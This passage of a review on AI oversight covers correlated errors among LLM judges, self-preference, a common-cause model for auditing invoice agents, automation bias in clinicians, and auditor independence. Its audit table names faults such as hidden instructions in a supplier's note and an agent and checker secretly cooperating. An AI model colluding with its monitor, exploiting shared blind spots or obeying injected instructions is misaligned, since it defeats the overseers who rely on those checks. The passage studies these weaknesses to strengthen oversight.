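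*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

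Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, gave the same wrong answers more often. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between the models.

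These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not the ρ in the formula above. The comparison with random guessing also exaggerates the effect somewhat. Some wrong options in an exam are more tempting than others, so even students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance.

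A model that judges another's work without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues tested this with the leaderboard data and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models because they couldn't give credit for correct answers they didn't know.

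A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. On the paper's scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

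Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers, and used the multiple-choice results to measure how accurate the models were and how similar their answers were. The judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%.

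They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this. If the trend continues, the models whose errors are hardest for people to spot will also be the most likely to share their errors with other models. These results show only a correlation, though. To test whether similarity causes the favourable scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do.

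The figure of two effective checkers comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli used nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. On a thousand pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

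All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the thousand items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even on the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

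Whether two models came from the same company mattered little. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Kohli also tried a panel with the best judge from each of the seven families, and it was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation.

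Disagreement among people about the right answer does not fully explain these shared errors. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On a different task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number of judges was 1.99.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for a panel of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Together they were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Model family, instruction style and the random seed used in training again did not fully explain the shared errors, although judges from the same family were noticeably more alike on one dataset.

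Nine judges therefore won't always count as two, because the number depends on the panel and the task. All these studies used short questions with a known answer, and checking a long record of an agent's work is a different task. The models that Kim, Goel and Kohli tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may share more of their errors or fewer. The studies do show that buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

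### Judges that favour their own answers

AI judges also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, which researchers call self-preference. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that dealt with this by using tasks with verifiable answers. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* never score their own answers, so it can test only whether they favour models from the same family.

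*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of how AI judges rank medical answers, compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with the ranking outside judges give that answer. If a judge ranks its own answer highly only because the answer is good, outside judges should rank it highly too, provided they can recognise a good answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount.

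Hiding which model wrote which answer does not prevent the bias, which appeared even when the judges were not told. When the researchers revealed the names, the bias fell by about 8%. The judges seem to favor a certain kind of answer, whether or not they are told that it is theirs. The scoring guide is not the cause either, because removing it did not weaken the bias.

A judge might prefer its own answer and still see what is wrong with it. The danger for oversight is that a checker finds a bad explanation convincing because it would have written the same one. If an invoice agent justifies a wrong payment, for example, another copy of its model is a poor choice to assess the justification.

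### A model of common causes

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply these ideas to audits of AI agents, using a method that engineers developed for backup equipment. Two excellent pumps can still stop together if they share a power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A component's beta factor is the share of its failures that have a common cause. An AI agent and the AI that checks it may likewise share a model, tool, safeguard or server.

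In the model, with probability γ (gamma), a fault in something the agent and its checkers share makes them all miss an error. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k checkers all miss the error is γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Adding checkers shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the chance never falls below γ. A single checker that shares nothing with the agent can therefore be more useful than any number of checkers that share its underlying model.

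Ghanem and Al-Bander set the beta factor at 0.90 if the checker uses the same model and tools as the agent, and at 0.70 if it uses a different version of the model. They use 0.46 for a model from a different vendor, a figure they derive from Kohli's panel. For a combination of several vendors' models and fixed rules, they use 0.05, the upper end of the range an international safety standard expects for diverse electronic equipment. If the agent and the checker each miss 10% of errors, the checker catches 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9% of the errors the agent missed in these four cases, respectively.

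They multiply these rates by the chance that the auditor reports what it catches, which they put at 90% for an outside firm and 60% for an internal team. This produces the comparison mentioned earlier between an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family and an internal team that uses different models, fixed rules and well-protected records. The results for four kinds of fault are:

| Fault | Outside firm, same model family | Internal team, different models |
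|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | 8.9% | 51.6% |
| Duplicate invoice with altered payee | 8.9% | 60.0% |
| Operator rewrites the log | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent and checker secretly cooperate | 8.9% | 51.6% |

The outside firm does better on rewritten logs. Both auditors have records that reveal any later change, so the result depends only on whether they report it, and the outside firm is more likely to. Ghanem and Al-Bander emphasise each auditor's lowest figure, 8.9% and 51.6%, because someone who wants to deceive an auditor will choose the kind of fault it is worst at finding.

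Ghanem and Al-Bander chose their inputs rather than measuring them, and other choices give quite different results. In a related case, where an internal team uses the agent's own model family, the detection rate is 5.9% for the faults the team is able to see, but it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other assumptions they consider plausible.

The most important assumption is that checkers from the agent's own model family are much worse than checkers from another vendor. Kohli's data only weakly support this. In the model, a beta factor of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, but Kohli found only about 0.44 between different models from the same company. If checkers from the same family were no worse than those from another vendor, the outside firm's worst result would rise from 8.9% to 45.8%, close to the internal team's 51.6% and above the 30.6% the team gets under the less generous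 assumption about its tools.

However, Kohli's pairs were different models with nothing else in common, such as GPT-4o and its smaller version. An auditor that runs the agent's exact model with the same tools and safeguards should share more of the agent's errors. The 0.90 may be reasonable for that case, though nobody has measured it.

Taiko Toeda, who repeated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, raised another objection, which they accept. The value of γ for different vendors, 4.6%, comes from the correlation between pairs of judges, which gives only an upper bound on γ. In the invoice example above, two checkers who each miss half of the hard errors both miss the same 5% of all errors, close to the figure in the common-cause model. But three such checkers all miss only 2.5%, and nine all miss 0.04%, while in the common-cause model the figure for nine is still 4.6%. Data on pairs therefore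 can't show whether a larger panel would help.

It takes at least three checkers to distinguish the two explanations, and Kohli had nine. His judges were wrong on about 32% of items on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. If common causes explained all of that correlation, all nine judges would have been wrong on about 16% of items, according to the formulas. The actual figure was 5.1%, about a third of that. If the judges' errors had been fully independent, all nine would almost never have been wrong on the same item. It is still unknown where AI auditors fall between these two cases.

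### Another vendor, a fixed rule or a person

The easiest remedy is probably to replace a checker that uses the agent's model with one that uses another vendor's. This should help most against problems specific to one model, such as a hidden instruction that works only on that model. The vendor's name is a poor guide to how much the checker's errors will differ from the agent's, so it makes more sense to measure the difference. A company could plant known errors among its invoices, give the invoices to the agent and several possible checkers, and see which checker catches the errors the agent misses. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, or hard in a different way, and the result may change when a vendor updates its model.

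A second checker can even make things worse. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and the first check stops 90 of them. It passes the other 910, of which 10, or 1.10%, are wrong. A second check that misses all the same errors catches none of the 10, but it mistakenly stops 45 good invoices. Now 10 of the remaining 865 are wrong, or 1.16%. The company has paid for another check and delayed 45 suppliers, and a slightly larger share of the invoices it pays are wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures include only missed errors, so they leave out this harm and will always make more auditing look better.

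A fixed rule avoids the shared model. A short program that compares the supplier, amount and bank account on each invoice with earlier payments doesn't interpret the text, so it can't follow instructions hidden there. It also gives the same result every time, so an outsider can rerun it to check. However, it may read the invoices through the same connector as the agent, and if the connector cuts off the last page, both will miss it. The person who wrote the rule may also have misunderstood the company's policy in the same way as the person who set up the agent. And the rule covers only the problems its author thought to include, so it will catch a duplicate invoice but not a fake supplier whose paperwork is in order.

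A person who repeats the task shares no software with the agent, at least if they work from the original documents. Kohli's results suggest that people also err differently from language models. On his three main datasets, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while labels from nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5. This comparison favors people, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of them had chosen, and because Kohli simulated the ten labels by drawing them at random from the totals, which removes any resemblance between particular people. A more convincing finding is that human disagreement about an item explained at most about a third of the models' shortfall in independence. The models were mostly failing together on items that were not especially hard for people.

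Separate people also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did in handling angles. A person who sees the agent's answer first may also be swayed by automation bias. And because people are slow, they can often check only a sample. A clerk who rechecks a random 50 of every 1,000 invoices will, on average, leave 95% of the agent's errors to the other checkers, even if the clerk never makes a mistake.

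## How human reviewers come to depend on the AI they check

A person who checks an AI system's work may depend on the system even if they share no software with it. The system may pick the cases the person sees, show its answer before the person has formed their own, and supply the reasons for that answer. It may produce work faster than anyone can read it, and after months of relying on it, the person may have lost some of the skill needed to disagree. Most experiments on this come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. Doctors who use AI advice have to notice when the AI is wrong, as overseers do, although they aren't formally overseers.

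### The cases a reviewer never sees

Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 decisions in a month and gets 200 of them wrong. It flags 300 decisions as doubtful and sends them to a reviewer. Those 300 contain 120 of the errors, and the reviewer catches 96. That is 80% of the errors in the flagged decisions but only 48% of all errors. The other 104 go through because the reviewer missed 24 and never saw the remaining 80.

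A more careful reviewer could catch some of the 24 errors but none of the 80, and nothing in the flagged pile shows that the 80 exist. To find out, the company has to check decisions the agent did not flag. Suppose someone checks a random 500 of those 9,700 decisions and finds 4 errors, a rate of 0.8%. At that rate, all 9,700 would contain about 78 errors, close to the true number of 80.

The estimate is this close partly by luck, since four errors are so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20 to 200. A sample of 2,000 would narrow it to roughly 50 to 120, but people would have to check nearly seven times as many decisions as the agent flagged. A sample of 50 would contain no errors about two-thirds of the time, and the company might then wrongly conclude that the agent flags everything important. The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises every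 error in it. The sample has to be random, because an agent that picked "typical" cases for checking would again be deciding what people see.

In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, AI determined how much human attention each mammogram got. The software scored each mammogram for risk. Most then went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, and only the riskiest went to two. Sánchez (2026) reports in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%.

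The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. These are a good check on the software because they come to light regardless of how it rated the scan. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so using the software did no detectable harm. However, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, while nobody looked at the 9,700 unflagged invoices.

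An AI tool can also steer a reviewer's attention within a single case. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten people read mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that for cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed their gaze settled on these images slightly less often.

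When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, by contrast, the readers did better than they did unaided, correctly clearing 39% of the cases instead of 21%. This suggests that people question a suggestion more readily than they notice a missing one. But the study was a small pilot, and 14 of its 60 cases were cancers that the tool had missed, a far higher share than a radiologist would see in ordinary screening.

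### Seeing the answer first

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

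| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm a real product would do. It compares readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, rather than to readings made without AI, so the right suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

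Experience mattered more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. The study had only nine readers.

The bias may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. In an earlier experiment led by Susanne Gaube, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. A reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer may therefore have much the same problem as one who starts from the AI's.

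The obvious remedy is to make people answer before they consult the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether this order matters. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to two groups, which worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and revised those answers. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards.

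The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. The doctors who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by about nine percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore did no detectable harm in this trial. One reason may be that the AI scored close to 90% on its own, so doctors who relied on it more usually improved their scores. Averages like these are little help in judging cases where the AI is wrong. Among the doctors who answered first, consulting the AI lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

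The order also changed the AI's answers, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it was given the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it wasn't. The two opinions are therefore independent only if neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer first.

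### Explanations and citations

An AI system's explanation should help a reviewer find errors, since a bad reason is often easier to spot than a bad conclusion. But in explaining itself, the system also selects the evidence the reviewer reads.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this dependence in 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported the AI's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

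In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

It was reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise. But people who rely on a usually reliable signal also tend to believe it when it is wrong. These percentages are based on small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting citations, so a physician who already half believed the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously.

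Other research on explanations is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. But *First Impressions* (2026) describes a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The reflection may have mattered more than the explanations, although a summary of one study can't settle that.

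### The pace of the work

If all 300 flagged invoices arrived in one eight-hour day, the reviewer would have about a minute and a half for each. With so little time, the reviewer might accept more of the agent's answers without checking them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects pathology experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue image, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their estimate. The main question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. This 7% rate stayed about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. These results are descriptive and come from a reduced dataset, so they are only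 weak evidence that time pressure does not make people defer more often.

AI can also slow the reviewer down. In Chen's mammography study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks and 34 seconds on a case with four or more. An AI system that flags too much takes time the reviewer could have spent on unflagged cases.

Some work leaves no useful time for review. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change code in complex software. Even the software's developers often don't understand the effects of such a change, so they learn little by watching the model make it, though they can test it.

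### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who can no longer do the task has no basis for disagreeing with the AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill among 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, whether a colonoscopy used the software depended on the date of the examination.

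Budzyń and colleagues compared two sets of colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

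But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline may have happened because the doctors had more work or different patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

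Another result makes lost skill a less certain explanation. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If they had lost skill but the AI made up for it, this figure should have been at least as high as before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to suspect that the patients or working conditions had changed.

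A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI detection tool. The figures below give the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
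|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between results before and after the doctors used the AI, for either the inexperienced or the experienced group. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

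The two studies measured slightly different things. The Norwegian trial used another company's tool and did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found the smallest growths. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the tool was removed. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, so they may have become less attentive on the days without it, rather than less skilled. Together, the studies leave it unclear whether a few months of AI use harms a specialist's skill, and neither shows what happens after years of use, or to people who learn the job with AI from the start.

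### What the remedies cost

If people must record their own answer before they see the AI's, they have something to compare it with, and the company can count how often they later abandon a right answer. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first spent 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for the others. The difference was not significant, but it grew to about 15% when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

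Answering first gives only partial protection, since the physicians in Chanda's study and the pathologists also did so. It probably works best for people who are confident in their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had been least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most sure.

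In a blinded second reading, another person does the task without seeing the first answer. Breast screening programmes typically have two radiologists read each scan independently and resolve any disagreement afterwards. This takes a lot of radiologists' time, and the 44% reduction in reading workload in the MASAI trial came largely from dropping most of the second readings. Blinded readers can also miss the same hard cases, for the reasons given in the previous section.

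A weaker form of blinding hides the source of an answer but still shows the answer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologists saw the first reader's marks, but for half the cases they did not know whether a person or an AI had made them. If wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its label, as Gaube's earlier experiment suggests, hiding the source won't do much to stop them from being misled.

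Random samples can reveal the 80 errors that the invoice reviewer never saw, but not the 24 that the reviewer saw but missed. The company can estimate that second number by planting errors. If it adds 50 wrong invoices to the pile and the reviewer catches 40 of them, the reviewer is probably missing about a fifth of the real errors too. Since the reviewer caught 96 real errors, the pile probably contained about 120. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

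The reviewer spends time on fake cases, however, and someone has to withdraw every fake invoice before the agent pays it. The estimate will also be too low if planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. If the company inserts the planted errors before the agent sorts its decisions, it can also test whether the agent flags them.

Regular practice without AI is supposed to preserve skill, but the people affected by that work lose the AI's help. Without it, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors could find polyps in roughly 32% of patients instead of 40%. It is also unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, so if AI did cause their decline, that much practice did not prevent it.

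Finally, a reviewer who disagrees needs the authority to overrule the AI, although people also overrule correct answers. In Chanda's study, the physician was wrong and the AI was right in 171 decisions, and physicians failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them. Formal authority can also be weak in practice. If a company demands a written reason for every rejection but none for an approval, a busy reviewer has an incentive to approve. Reviewers may also need protection from managers who dislike what they report.

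### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human review can make things worse. The 41 policies he surveyed typically let governments use algorithms for sensitive decisions as long as a person stays involved. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice, reject correct advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

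If he is right, the rule makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use without stopping it from doing harm. It also moves the blame from the agency that bought the algorithm, and the company that sold it, to the employee who approved its output. In the invoice example, the company could truthfully say that a person reviews every doubtful payment, even though more than half of the errors go through.

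Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject that case. He does not want the algorithm to decide without people.

Some replies accept much of the criticism but aim to improve oversight. Laux proposes institutions in which overseers must justify their decisions, share them with others and serve for limited periods, instead of simply being trusted. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, concede that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. They argue that oversight should not rest on one person at the end of the process. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might watch for a gradual decline in the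 AI's accuracy, and a compliance officer might order the developer to retrain it. Gaube and colleagues would judge the whole arrangement by whether it reduces harm.

Manheim and Homewood also believe that human review can work, but they want whoever builds the system to make a substantive argument that the review works. In practice, Green asks much the same of government agencies. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen when nobody can produce the evidence. Green's proposal would bar the agency from using the algorithm, while a rule that merely requires a reviewer would allow the agency to use it.

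Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also open to dispute, and the evidence supports a weaker version. People catch some of an AI system's errors, but the number varies so much that having a reviewer shows very little unless someone measures what the reviewer catches. The physicians in Chanda's study kept their right answer in 65% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and MASAI's radiologists did well with AI support. But these were specialists working in their own field, and an official with a large caseload and little training may do worse.

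### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

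The law names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough. In one trial in Sánchez's review, wrong AI advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Article 14 does not require anyone to plant errors, sample unflagged cases or measure how many mistakes the overseers catch. A company might therefore give its reviewer good training and a stop button and still not learn about the 80 errors that the reviewer never sees.

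The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work. This resembles a second reading, but the article does not require the two people to be unaware of each other's answer, and both start from the AI's proposed match.

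The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

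## Who appoints and pays the watcher

The company under audit usually appoints and pays the outside auditor, so it may be able to put pressure on the auditor, as it can on its own reviewers.

Suppose the company with the invoice agent hires an outside firm to audit the agent, and the firm makes a profit of $50,000. The company then decides whether to keep the firm for four more years at the same annual profit. The firm has a 90% chance of staying if its report is clean and a 50% chance if it is critical. A critical report costs the firm an average of $80,000 in future profit (40% of $200,000), more than it made on the audit. In this invented example, the firm has a financial reason to soften its report even though nobody offers a bribe or asks it to lie.

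### How payment bends a finding

Credit rating agencies are the usual warning about repeat business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they sold. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recount. Investors relied on the ratings, and many top-rated securities turned out to contain risky mortgages. The US government had officially designated the agencies, but the banks could still choose among them. (Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in the subject, since several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights.)

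Payment can also influence an auditor who would never knowingly sign a false report. An audit involves many small judgements, such as how many records to sample, whether to spend another day on an odd result, and whether a fault is serious enough to report. An auditor who hopes for a clean result may accept the first innocent explanation of an anomaly but demand more evidence before calling it a fault, and each of these choices may look reasonable on its own.

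Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual form of this bias "moral seduction". For example, an auditor might let a doubtful item pass because it is small. The next year the client presents a slightly larger one, and objecting to it would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. After several years the auditor is approving items that a newcomer would reject, without ever deciding to mislead anyone. If this is how most bias arises, threatening to punish fraud will do little to prevent it, because the auditors don't believe they are committing fraud.

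In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a test of whether auditors favour the companies that hire them. They gave 139 professional auditors ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules. Since the clients were imaginary, the result suggests that merely taking a side shifts an auditor's judgement, but it doesn't show how large the shift is when real fees are at stake.

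### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

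Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so auditors could not lose the next year's work by writing a critical report. A central pool paid them a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported them accurately. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

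The researchers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The auditors had therefore reported at most about one violator in eight.

Given this, Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it catches looks optimistic. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of Gujarat's auditors may never have taken a proper measurement and a large firm that audits AI may have more reputation to lose. But Gujarat's auditors were also outside firms, and paying them through the plants led to nearly worthless reports.

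Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest or more skilled auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the reductions came mostly from the worst polluters. These plants presumably had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could fine or close them. If nobody had been able to act on the reports, better incentives for the auditors might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

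The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the higher fee. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because a chimney's emissions have a legal limit and a second person with the same instrument can check the first reading. AI auditors often have no agreed limit and no agreed way to measure.

### Boeing's certifiers

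Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the watchers are employees of the company they watch. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some manufacturers' employees certify parts of the design on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing selected and paid these engineers, known as authorised representatives, though they were supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

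The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from one sensor. The FAA eventually left the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people.

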